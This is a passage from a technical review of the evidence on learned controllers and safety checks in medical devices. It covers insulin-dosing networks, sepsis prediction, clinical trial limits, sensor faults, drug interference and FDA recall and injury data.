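Both monitors depend on a correct glucose reading. The simulated faults were inside the controller, while the monitor received the true signal. If the CGM reads 80 mg/dL too high, the monitor and the controller receive the same wrong number, so the controller may give an overdose that the monitor doesn't flag.

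Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this problem by corrupting the sensor data as well. They added up the gaps between forecasts and readings, as in the formula above, and with a low enough threshold this check caught every simulated sensor attack. The system then reconstructed the patient's state from earlier trusted readings. It kept 88.7% of the runs in range instead of 92.8%, and glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 3.5% instead of 0.7%. The check took time to react, and the reconstructed values contained errors.

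These are good results, but the test conditions were favourable. Each patient had a personal model, trained on three-quarters of that patient's simulations and tested on the rest, with the same types of fault in both. The researchers could test only the forecasts on real recordings, because these contained few hazards. The typical forecast error was 6.3 mg/dL in data from a clinical trial and 7.7 mg/dL in data from users of open-source systems. The 30-minute network's errors in the two simulators were 0.4 and 2.9 mg/dL.

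### Missed meals

When a user forgets to announce a meal, the sensor readings are still correct, so checking the sensor cannot reveal the omission. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, tried to recognise unannounced meals from the relationship between glucose and insulin. Their software turns the two signals into a greyscale image, which a neural network classifies as "meal" or "no meal".

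The data came from five people using an AID system, who ate 55 snacks without taking insulin for them. The researchers used the period from 30 minutes before each snack to two hours after it as an example of a missed meal, and the next two and a half hours as an example of no meal. They then trained a separate network for each person.

Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, because the two classes were the same size. Even this small advantage may be partly due to how the test was set up. Each class had more than 1,500 images from only 55 snacks, so many of the images must have come from the same snack. If images from one snack were in both the training and test sets, the network had an easier task than it would face with a new meal. The "no meal" periods also always followed a snack, when glucose may have been coming back down, so the network could have learned to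 tell rising glucose from falling glucose.

The study does not report false alarms per day or detection delay. A day contains nearly ten periods of two and a half hours, so if the network wrongly flagged 36% of them, in line with its average error, it would raise roughly three or four false alarms a day. Each example also included two hours of data after the snack, by which time a dose of insulin would be very late.

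### Unfamiliar patients in medical records

Faulty sensors tend to leave a recognisable trace, but an unfamiliar patient may have no single odd measurement. Developers therefore often hope that the model's uncertainty will reveal the problem. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this in *Trust Issues*. They trained models on intensive care records that excluded clinically distinct groups of patients, then checked whether the models were less certain about those groups. They tried many standard techniques, including measuring disagreement among several networks, but almost none gave convincing results.

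The reason is partly mathematical. A simple classifier turns a weighted sum of measurements $z$ into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a measurement of 2 contributes 1 to the sum in a logistic regression model and nothing else contributes, so the model gives a probability of 73%. If someone enters 200 by mistake, the sum becomes 100 and the probability rises to practically 100%, so the impossible value makes the model more confident. Many neural networks behave similarly far from their training data, where their output changes linearly with the input. Several such networks can all become confident in the same answer, and their disagreement then disappears on the inputs it is most needed to detect.

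*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2023), a larger comparison using newer intensive care databases, had more encouraging results for extreme cases. Existing detectors could recognise patients very unlike the training data, but still had difficulty with patients who were only moderately different. Scores taken from the predictor's output did poorly by themselves and improved considerably when combined with a measure of distance from the training data.

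Patients who differ moderately from those in the training data may pose a greater danger for a medical controller than extreme inputs do. A limit check can reject a blood pressure reading of 1,200 mmHg, but a frail 85-year-old whose measurements all fall within the adult range could pass every check.

A detector can also raise a false alarm, because it scores how unusual an input is rather than how badly the controller will handle it. For example, a patient with an extremely rare but irrelevant blood result might trigger an alarm although the recommended dose is fine. A useful test therefore has to compare the alarms with the controller's actual errors as well as with a list of excluded patients.

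### What more training data cannot fix

Better algorithms and more data may improve these results, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that there are limits. They considered a detector that learns only from ordinary data and must then handle unfamiliar data of unknown kinds. They call detection learnable if the detector's error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

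One of their results is that this is impossible when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, a reading of 65 mg/dL may come from an ordinary patient with a real low or from a situation that never occurred in training. A detector that flags every 65 is wrong about the ordinary patients, while one that accepts every 65 misses the unfamiliar situations. The better choice depends on which group is more common in use, and this can't be learned from training data that contain only ordinary patients, however many there are.

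Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input never overlap, if the range of possible inputs is unlimited and the detector's flexibility is limited. They found that detection is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite, the two kinds do not overlap, and the detector is flexible enough.

The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible kind of unfamiliar data, so detectors can still be useful. A developer who expects compression lows can design a detector for their shape, as Baysal and colleagues did. An additional measurement, such as a finger-stick test, can also remove an overlap.

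### A sepsis predictor that can decline to answer

The most prominent hospital software that rejects unfamiliar inputs is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis a few hours ahead but does not control any treatment. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

COMPOSER stores examples of patients with and without sepsis. It uses conformal prediction, a ranking method, to test how well a new patient fits each group. If the patient fits neither, the software labels the case indeterminate and gives no risk score. This can prevent some false alarms, but staff then have to judge the patient without the software's help.

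Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues studied COMPOSER in clinical use (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, 2024). Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using it in December 2022, and it sent alerts to nurses. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, from nearly two years before the departments adopted the software to about five months after. The researchers used the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without it.

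In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early sepsis treatments was 5.0 points higher. Earlier treatment could plausibly explain the lower mortality, but a before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes in the same months, such as different staffing or a different mix of infections. The period after the introduction also ran only from December to April, so it did not include a summer.

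The study compared the whole alert system with no alert system, so it cannot show how much of the benefit, if any, came from declining to score unfamiliar patients. Measuring that would require comparing COMPOSER with a version that scores every patient.

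## Clinical trials of learned controllers

COMPOSER alerts staff but does not set a treatment. A few learned systems have chosen insulin doses for people, either delivering them through a pump or recommending them to a doctor. Their trials have been small and short, and have excluded many of the patients most likely to produce unfamiliar inputs.

### A network that copies a conventional controller

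The University of Virginia's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP) is a neural network that copies UMPC, the university's model predictive controller. Its developers ran UMPC for about 4.5 million simulated days and trained the network on the results, according to Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The network calculates a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for UMPC. In UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, Boris Kovatchev, who led the work, called its test in people the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

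Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used the network and UMPC for 18 hours each under supervision in a hotel, in random order, with the same meals and activities both times. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report time in range of 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with UMPC. Rodrigues and colleagues report 87.25% for UMPC and an adjusted difference of 0.63 percentage points between the controllers, or about seven minutes in 18 hours. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with UMPC. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, the study was too small to test formally whether the network was as good as UMPC.

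The researchers also ran both algorithms simultaneously on the same inputs. The insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, about 4% of a typical background rate of 0.75, though a few individual differences could have been much larger. If this comparison covered the sessions in which the network controlled dosing, it is better evidence than a test on old recordings, because the network's own doses affected its later inputs, which is how a copy's errors can compound.

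The network had trained only on virtual patients, so real people were already a modest distribution shift, and it handled them well enough. The trial tested little shift beyond that. All the participants already used Control-IQ, a commercial AID system, and the researchers set up both controllers with a week of each person's pump data. The trial excluded people with a seizure disorder, active heart disease, or an episode of severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis in the past year. Anyone who started a course of steroids had to postpone the hotel stay, so the trial could not show how the network performs when insulin is less effective.

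### A smaller network at home

Pryor and colleagues tested a smaller network in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). Their system, AIDANET, can work without meal announcements. Its network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version.

Six adults used AIDANET for seven days and their usual treatment for another seven, in random order. With AIDANET, they announced no meals on five days, counted carbohydrates on one, and used a simplified meal dose on another. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual treatment. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual treatment, a difference of about ten minutes a day. With six people, either difference could easily be due to chance.

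ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* describes considerable protection for participants. They first used the system in a hotel for about 36 hours, with unannounced meals and about an hour of exercise a day. Staff then monitored them remotely at home. Each participant needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures for severe hypoglycaemia and lived with them or within about 30 minutes of them. The trial excluded people who had recently taken steroids, were planning surgery or had advanced kidney disease. The registry lists eight participants, two more than the published results cover.

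Neither registry entry lists a test with false or missing sensor readings. Some participants probably had a compression low or a dropout during their week at home. To learn from these events, the researchers would have to find them and compare the doses given with what the person needed.

### The remaining 1%

Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the compact network's small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. In a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, a difference of that size changes glucose by only 1.6 mg/dL. The review describes the check as a retrospective analysis and does not identify the data. If the data came from ordinary use, most of it would cover ordinary hours, and the network could do badly in rare situations without lowering the 99% much.

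At one dose every five minutes, 1% is about three doses a day. The figure doesn't limit the size of the errors, which could be 0.04 units or 2, and 2 extra units would lower this person's glucose by 100 mg/dL. Three scattered errors may cancel out, but 1% of a year is more than three and a half days, and the errors could all occur in the same kind of situation, such as the hour after a sensor fault.

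Errors within the limit could still add up. If every dose were 0.03 units too high for four hours, the person would receive an extra 1.4 units, nearly as much as the overdose from a reading of 190 when true glucose is 110. If the sensor was accurate, the controller would normally correct some of this as glucose fell.

The same analysis found no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is reassuring, although the insulin that causes low glucose usually enters the body an hour or two earlier, when glucose is still higher. The result also gives no assurance of safety when the sensor reads 110 mg/dL but true glucose is 60 mg/dL.

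Perfect agreement with UMPC would not solve the problem of false readings either, because the copy would repeat UMPC's mistakes. If UMPC would give 1.6 units in response to a false reading of 190, so would the copy. The developers can test for both problems in a simulator. The largest deviation from UMPC on deliberately strange inputs would be more informative than the 99th percentile deviation on typical ones.

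### Wider trials and meal detection

A larger trial has since tested AIDANET on a broader group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)* describes a plan for 36 participants aged 14 to 60 at three sites, half with an HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over the past few months) of 8% to 12%. Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues (2026) published the trial as *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System*. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, reports that the 34 participants had better glucose control with the fully closed loop than with their usual hybrid systems. Another trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, compares AIDANET alone with AIDANET plus a dosing rule from reinforcement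 learning.

Other developers use a neural network for only part of the control task. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised crossover trial of a system in which a neural network detects unannounced meals and recommends insulin for them. The system detected 83.3% of meals, with an average delay of 25.9 minutes. Of its detections, 16.6% were false, so about one in six could lead to insulin for a meal that the participant had not eaten. The rebound in sensor readings after a compression low is one possible cause of such errors.

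### Insulin advice that doctors approved

In hospital, a doctor can check a learned system's dose before the patient gets it. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. For half of them, software recommended the next day's insulin and doctors reviewed its advice on their morning rounds. Senior diabetes specialists chose the doses for the other half.

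Over five days, time in range averaged 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 points. This met the non-inferiority criterion that Ying and colleagues had set in advance, which allowed the software to be up to 6 points worse. No patient in either group had ketoacidosis or a glucose below 40 mg/dL.

The doses depended on finger-stick measurements before meals and at bedtime. Patients also wore a CGM, but only to measure the results, so the trial did not test how the software responds to a noisy or faulty CGM. It also excluded patients with severe infections, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or surgery during their stay. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it did not cover people whose glucose was high because of acute illness, or those on steroids or medical nutrition. These patients are common on general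 wards, where they hope the software will help.

The doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), but this rate does not show how well they would catch an error. They could have agreed this often because the advice was good or because they were busy and approved nearly everything. If the software made no dangerous recommendations, the eight rejections were differences of opinion. If it made 20 and the doctors rejected eight of them, they missed 12, and the adoption rate would be the same.

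Researchers could measure that by mixing known errors into the recommendations for simulated patients and counting how many the doctors reject. Some of the errors should come from a false glucose reading, because a doctor who sees the same wrong number as the software may find the wrong dose reasonable. Any protection the review provides would not carry over to a pump, which makes a new decision every five minutes.

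An earlier trial at one of the same hospitals tested a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 inpatients to build a model of how patients respond to insulin. Their policy learned partly by trying doses on this model and partly by copying doctors. The model was fairly rough, with glucose predictions off by an average of about 38 mg/dL on test patients and 41 mg/dL on patients from another dataset.

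Sixteen inpatients then received five days of treatment with the policy's advice. Their time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time below range hardly changed. The trial had no comparison group, and people who enter hospital to get their glucose under control would probably improve anyway.

Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. In an earlier study of 40 treatment plans, adoption rose to 77.5% at the second of two reviews, held at least two weeks apart. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. Greater trust helps if the advice is sound, but it could also make doctors less likely to notice a bad recommendation.

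The researchers had tested the system with random noise and missing data before the trial, but only in simulation. The training records excluded patients who were acutely ill, had surgery or took steroids, so the policy would have had little basis for treating them.

### Seven trials in the systematic review

Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin treatment up to July 2026 and found seven, including Ying's, NAP and the AIDANET pilot. They found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis or serious adverse events, and judged short-term safety acceptable in the settings studied. They rated only one trial as having a low risk of bias, and called for larger, longer trials.

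The verdict covers very different kinds of software. Only NAP and AIDANET used a neural network to set the pump's insulin throughout. One of the others was a voice assistant on Amazon Alexa that applied dosing rules approved by clinicians. It helped people reach a suitable dose much faster than usual care did, mainly by adjusting the dose more often. Because its dosing rules were not learned, its good safety record provides almost no evidence about the safety of neural networks.

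A further trial tested a model predictive controller that used exercise data from a smartwatch. A neural network stopped insulin when it predicted low blood glucose. The comparison system had the same network, so the trial could not show whether the network prevented low blood glucose.

The last two systems, ABC4D and PEPPER, suggested meal doses by adapting what had worked in similar past situations. Neither significantly improved time in range over an ordinary dose calculator. Users accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, which may have limited ABC4D's effect. In PEPPER, safety limits restricted a median of 5% of the recommended doses, though some of those doses may have been harmless.

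Serious events occur in trials of this size. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* lists two in the PEPPER trial, one of them a severe overnight episode of low blood glucose. Both happened while participants were using the ordinary calculator, but two events are too few to show that PEPPER was safer.

### Intensive care and anaesthesia

Some learned dosing systems for sicker patients have so far been tested on past cases. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* trained an insulin policy called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 patients. The policy's estimated reward was 1.29 points above the clinicians' in internal testing, but only 0.39 points above in an external group of 649 patients. It also lost most of its advantage in dosing accuracy, as its average error rose from 0.9 to 1.90 units while the clinicians' rose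 from 1.97 to 2.24. The anaesthesia system that Chen and colleagues tested on past cases is at a similar stage.

### What no events can show

Suppose serious events happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per person-week. The chance of seeing none in $T$ person-weeks is

$$\Pr(\text{no events})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

The highest rate compatible with no events at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

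$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

Six people each used AIDANET at home for a week, so $T$ is 6 person-weeks and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.5 per person-week, or 26 per person-year. No serious events occurred, but this result is compatible with any rate up to that limit, which would be unacceptable for a pump. The true rate is probably far lower, but six person-weeks of data are too few to show it.

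The table applies the same formula to the other trials, assuming that everyone completed the planned treatment.

| Trial | Use of the learned system | Event that did not occur | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 15 people, 18 hours | Any adverse event | One every 4 days of use |
| AIDANET pilot, at home | 6 people, 7 days | Serious adverse event | One every 2 weeks |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 people, 5 days | Low needing clinical intervention, or high glucose with ketosis | One every 4 weeks |
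| Ying and colleagues | 75 people, 5 days | Glucose below 40 mg/dL, or ketoacidosis | One every 18 weeks |

Even these limits may be too optimistic, because events are not independent if some people are much more prone to them than others. If the controller worked badly for one user in ten, a random group of six would include no such user 53% of the time. The trials also excluded many people at higher risk and had staff or companions ready to step in, so the limits apply to selected patients under supervision.

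The input that causes a failure may also never occur in a short trial. If a large false high reading occurs once per person-year, the chance of at least one in six person-weeks is about 11%. If half of these readings lead to a serious low, the chance of seeing that harm is under 6%.

To show that serious events happen less than once in 100 person-years, a trial would need about 300 person-years with no such event, for example 300 people followed for a year. If one event occurred, it would need about 474 person-years. The AIDANET pilot's home phase covered a little over a tenth of a person-year, so harms this rare would probably be detected only after approval.

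## Injuries and malfunctions reported from devices in use

Devices on sale reach far more people than a trial does, so injury reports can reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial. Since 2024, makers have reported more than 2,100 serious injuries associated with faults in glucose sensors and insulin pumps. None of the recall notices lists a learned controller as the cause, but very few people use one. In the reported faults, a person acted on a false reading, a conventional controller read its data incorrectly, or a pump stopped on its own.

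### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give glucose readings that were too low. It traced the fault to one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors to the US. About half had already expired or been used. By 7 January 2026, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. None of the seven deaths occurred in the US, according to Abbott's earlier announcement.

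The FDA describes harm that results from people's decisions after a falsely low glucose reading. They may eat sugar, or skip or delay an insulin dose, which raises a glucose level that may already be high. Preston Hollow Press' *FreeStyle Libre 3 Recall Linked to 7 Deaths Alarms Diabetics* describes a lawsuit alleging that this happened to a 68-year-old man, who consumed sugar while his sensor read falsely low. Paramedics measured his glucose at 551 mg/dL, and he died the next day. This is one side's account of a single death, and it does not involve automatic dosing.

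Neither Abbott's announcement nor the FDA's notice breaks down the 860 injuries by how people received their insulin, so it is unknown whether any involved automated delivery. Some could have, because the notice includes instructions for people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device, and Abbott lists the iLet, the t:slim X2 and the twiist among the automated systems that work with its 15-day sensor.

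In such a system, a controller aiming for 110 mg/dL would hold true glucose near 170 if the sensor always read 60 too low, and near 250 if it read 140 too low. Automating insulin delivery also doesn't stop the user from eating sugar unnecessarily, one of the dangers in the FDA's account. The user may eat in response to a low-glucose alarm while the pump withholds insulin because of the same false reading.

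Certain Libre 3 sensors were recalled in September 2024 because they could have the opposite fault and read too high. The American College of Physicians' *Recall, expanded indication for different CGMs* (2024) mentions two reported injuries and warns of severe hypoglycaemia. For people using insulin, a false high is usually more dangerous than a false low. The injury totals, two against 860, do not contradict that, because they also depend on how many faulty sensors people wore, how large the errors were and how long they lasted.

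### Gaps that the software misread

The clearest example of a sensor problem affecting an automatic dose is a defect in Control-IQ+, the controller on Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps. Galeano and colleagues classify its predecessor, Control-IQ, as model predictive control, so Control-IQ+ is very probably conventional too.

When a pump loses contact with its continuous glucose monitor (CGM), the software must estimate the glucose trend across the gap. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) reports that software version 7.9 miscalculated this trend if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The record covers 85 Mobi pumps. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ and let the pump deliver their programmed rates.

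For a reading $g_a$ before the gap and $g_b$ after it, the correct average trend is

$$\frac{g_b-g_a}{t_b-t_a}$$

The FDA's record does not explain why the threshold was 255 mg/dL. Because 255 is the largest whole number that eight bits can hold, one guess is that the software stored higher readings in too little space, which would turn 260 into 4. If glucose was 260 before a 30-minute gap and 200 after it, the true trend would be −2 mg/dL a minute. The software would instead calculate a rise from 4 to 200, or 6.5 mg/dL a minute, and might add insulin while glucose was falling. If the 260 came after the gap, the software would calculate a steep fall and withhold insulin. This guess fits both errors in the record.

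Whatever the cause, the failure occurred only when a gap and a high reading came together, so a test with random sensor noise would probably miss it, as would a test with many gaps at ordinary glucose levels. Each condition is common in people with diabetes, and the failure could occur even when the CGM readings were accurate.

A second defect affected many more devices. PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology, Control-IQ+ technology* (2025) reproduces an FDA record of 122,958 units in which Control-IQ+, paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, could give an unexpected automatic correction dose. The FDA classifies recalls by how badly a fault could hurt someone, and it put this one in Class II, its middle category, and the recall of 85 pumps in Class I, the most serious.

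### Pumps that stopped without a good reason

The largest injury count concerns false alarms in the Tandem Mobi insulin pump. The pump stops delivery when it detects a blockage in the insulin's path, and some pumps detected blockages that did not exist. Delivery then stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice of November 2026, gives Tandem's count as 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists the recall as Class I. Tandem recommended removing the identified pumps from use and sent new instructions to all other Mobi users.

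The controller that calculates the insulin dose may have worked correctly in these cases. A separate safety check received the wrong input and then overrode the controller. The notice mentions no learned component in either.

An insulin pump normally delivers only fast-acting insulin, so its user has no slower insulin to fall back on. If a false blockage alarm stops the pump and the user sleeps through it, they may go for hours with almost no insulin, as they would with a real blockage. A less sensitive detector would stop the pump by mistake less often, but it would also take longer to detect a real blockage.

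Two other Tandem recalls follow the same pattern. In the Mobi, a software error could make the pump register a failure of the motor that vibrates to alert the user, and insulin delivery then stopped. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, and FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* dates the Class I classification to 5 November. In the t:slim X2, a speaker problem could trigger an error that stopped delivery. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 59 injuries and 700 adverse events, which include confirmed high glucose without any treatment.

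Stopping an insulin pump is a treatment decision, and it can become dangerous after a few hours. A false alarm from a vibration motor seems a poor reason to take that risk, though there is a case for stopping a pump that can no longer warn its user.

| Recall | False input or fault | What acted on it | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors, 2025 | Glucose reads too low | People; automated delivery unknown | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |
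| Libre 3 sensors, 2024 | Glucose reads too high | Not specified | 2 injuries |
| Mobi, 2026 | Blockage that does not exist | Pump's own safety check | 1,248 serious injuries |
| Mobi, 2025 | Motor failure that did not happen | Pump's own safety check | 4 serious injuries |
| t:slim X2, 2025 | Speaker problem | Pump's error handling | 700 adverse events, 59 injuries |

### A child with repeated compression lows

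Compression lows can cause similar trouble even when the sensor works properly. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* covers two weeks in which a ten-year-old boy used a Libre 3 sensor with CamAPS FX, a conventional model predictive controller. The controller repeatedly cut his insulin after false lows, which let his glucose rise too high.

His caregivers gave 18 manual correction doses in the 14 days. After each dose, they had to watch him for another 90 to 120 minutes, because the controller had also resumed its own deliveries and the combined doses could cause a real low. They intervened on 12 of the 14 nights, usually for an hour or two. The boy's glucose went above 250 mg/dL 12 times, with a peak of 419, and below 70 mg/dL 14 times, with a minimum of 39.

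The report shows that a false low can start this sequence in an ordinary home. It is much weaker evidence of how much compression contributed to the boy's trouble, because it does not give the number of compression lows, how many of the 14 low events were false, or how many finger-stick tests confirmed the errors. By the rough figure used earlier, an hour without background insulin raises an adult's glucose by about 38 mg/dL. At that rate, a rise from 110 to 419 mg/dL would take about eight hours, so a brief suspension alone is unlikely to explain the peak. Meals or a failing infusion set could also have contributed. His caregivers changed the set five times in the two weeks.

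The sensor may also have been faulty. The boy was born in December 2015, so if he was already ten during the observation, it took place after Abbott's warning about falsely low Libre 3 readings. The report does not mention the recall or a check of the serial numbers. A defective sensor would cause the same controller response, but the remedy would be to replace the sensor rather than change the boy's sleeping position.

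In the overnight recordings used for Baysal and colleagues' detector, about 3% of readings were compression lows. In an eight-hour night with a reading every five minutes, that is about three readings, or 15 minutes. If a typical event lasts half an hour, one happens roughly every second night on average. The rate probably differs widely between people who sleep on their sensor and people who don't. The recordings date from 2014 or earlier, and newer sensors may react differently to pressure.

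### Drugs that disturb a glucose sensor

Drugs are a common source of the lasting, one-sided errors that noise filters cannot remove. Most continuous glucose monitors measure an electric current produced by a chemical reaction with glucose, and some other substances add to that current.

In its review of the Libre 3, the FDA warns that taking more than 500 mg of vitamin C a day, which is easy to do with supplements, may raise glucose readings and hide a severe low. In a closed loop, the controller would also give insulin in response to the falsely high readings. If the supplement raised every reading by 20 mg/dL, a controller aiming for 110 would hold true glucose near 90, leaving less room for error during exercise or after too large a meal dose.

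Acetaminophen (paracetamol) had a larger effect on an older Dexcom sensor. In *Effect of Acetaminophen on CGM Glucose in an Outpatient Setting*, Maahs, DeSalvo and colleagues (2015) gave 1,000 mg to people with type 1 diabetes. Two hours later, the sensor read about 60 mg/dL above a blood glucose meter on average. A controller that corrected the whole difference would give about 1.2 unneeded units of insulin to someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit. Dexcom's later sensors tolerate ordinary doses of the drug, so this error is mostly a problem of the past.

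These errors are hard to detect from the trace alone. The false rise after a tablet develops over an hour or more, like the rise after a slow meal, which is too gradual to trigger any reasonable limit on the rate of change. A controller that detects unannounced meals might respond to it with a meal dose. A finger-stick test would reveal the error, unless the drug also affects the meter. The simplest precaution is for the user to record the drug in the device, if the device allows this.

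### Ketamine and the depth of anaesthesia

Ketamine causes a different error in the bispectral index (BIS). Most anaesthetics slow the brain's electrical activity as they deepen unconsciousness, and the index falls. Ketamine adds fast activity, which the index scores as lighter anaesthesia, so the score can rise as the patient becomes more deeply anaesthetised. Anaesthetists have measured rises of ten points or more after a single dose.

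Suppose a conventional controller is holding the score at 50 with a propofol concentration of 3 micrograms per millilitre, and the anaesthetist gives ketamine for pain. The score climbs to 62. If each extra microgram per millilitre of propofol lowers the score by 8 points, the controller has to raise the concentration to 4.5 to bring the score back to 50. The patient now has 50% more propofol as well as the ketamine, so blood pressure may fall and waking may take longer.

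The display would show a score of 50, the target, throughout the later part of this overdose. An alarm that compares the score with its target would not sound once the controller had finished adding propofol. The rising propofol rate and falling blood pressure are better signs of the overdose. An anaesthetist who gave the ketamine knows to ignore the higher score, but the controller cannot account for the ketamine unless someone enters the dose.

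A learned controller could do better if it were trained on cases involving ketamine and its inputs recorded when the patient received the drug. Without that input, it might learn from those cases only that the right response to the same score is sometimes more propofol and sometimes less.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Manufacturers calibrate pulse oximeters on volunteers whose oxygen levels they also measure from blood samples. Pigment in darker skin absorbs some of the oximeter's light, so if most of the volunteers had light skin, the calibration is less accurate for patients with darker skin. The error resembles a distribution shift inside the sensor, and the controller receives it as a biased oxygen reading.

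Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. In the University of Michigan data, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which usually looks acceptable, the oxygen saturation in the blood sample was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The researchers used the race recorded in the chart, a crude substitute for measured skin colour, and could include only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test. Even so, a threefold difference is large. Many of these patients were receiving extra oxygen, the treatment that an automatic ventilator adjusts.

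Suppose a ventilator adjusts oxygen to keep the oximeter reading at 94%, and the oximeter reads 7 points too high. A patient with a true saturation of 91% shows 98%, so the controller reduces the oxygen until the reading reaches 94% and the true saturation is 87%. The patient's saturation was acceptable until the controller lowered it, and every reading looked safe. A clinician adjusting the oxygen by hand from the same monitor could make the same mistake, but an automatic controller might make it more consistently, because a cautious nurse may leave the oxygen alone at 98%.

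Averaging the readings would not change this error. An occasional blood sample could measure the patient's own offset, which the software could then apply for a while. The offset can change with blood flow and probe position, so one sample would not be enough for the rest of the stay.

### Why injury counts are not rates

Injury totals such as 860 and 1,248 cannot be used to compare devices. In the US, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, but patients and most doctors report only if they choose to, so many injuries never reach the FDA. Some reported injuries also have causes other than the device. Drug reports have the same weakness. *Adverse events administering glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* explains that the FDA's voluntary drug database can reveal warning signs but cannot measure how often an event happens.

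A count of reported injuries is weak evidence of how often a device injures people, because many injuries may go unreported. By November 2025, Abbott knew of 57 severe events in the US involving Libre 3 sensors, and people had used at most about 1.5 million of the affected sensors. That is about one reported event per 26,000 sensors. But if people reported only 5% of the injuries, the true number would be 1,140, or about one per 1,300 sensors.

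The sensors might also have caused far fewer than 57 injuries. A sensor lasts about two weeks, so 1.5 million of them provide roughly 57,500 person-years of use. If users had ketoacidosis once per 100 person-years, about 575 cases would occur among people wearing these sensors, even if every sensor worked perfectly. If people who suspected their sensor reported a tenth of those cases after the warning, that would account for all 57 reports. That is an extreme assumption, and Abbott's own tests did find a real defect. We can't tell from the number of reports alone whether the sensors caused 57 injuries, 1,140 or hardly any.

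Publicity also affects the count. The FDA's first alert, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, reports 736 serious injuries worldwide by 14 November 2025. Over the next eight weeks, during which Abbott wrote to its customers, the total rose by 124 while the number of deaths stayed at seven. Some of the additional injuries may have been new, and others may have been old ones that people only then connected with the sensor.

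To show that a false reading caused an injury, an investigator would need the sensor trace, a blood measurement from about the same time, and a record of what the person ate and how much insulin they received. For an automated system, the investigator would also need the controller's log, to see whether the controller changed the dose because of the false reading. One case with these records can establish a cause better than many brief reports.

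### Studies that know how many people were at risk

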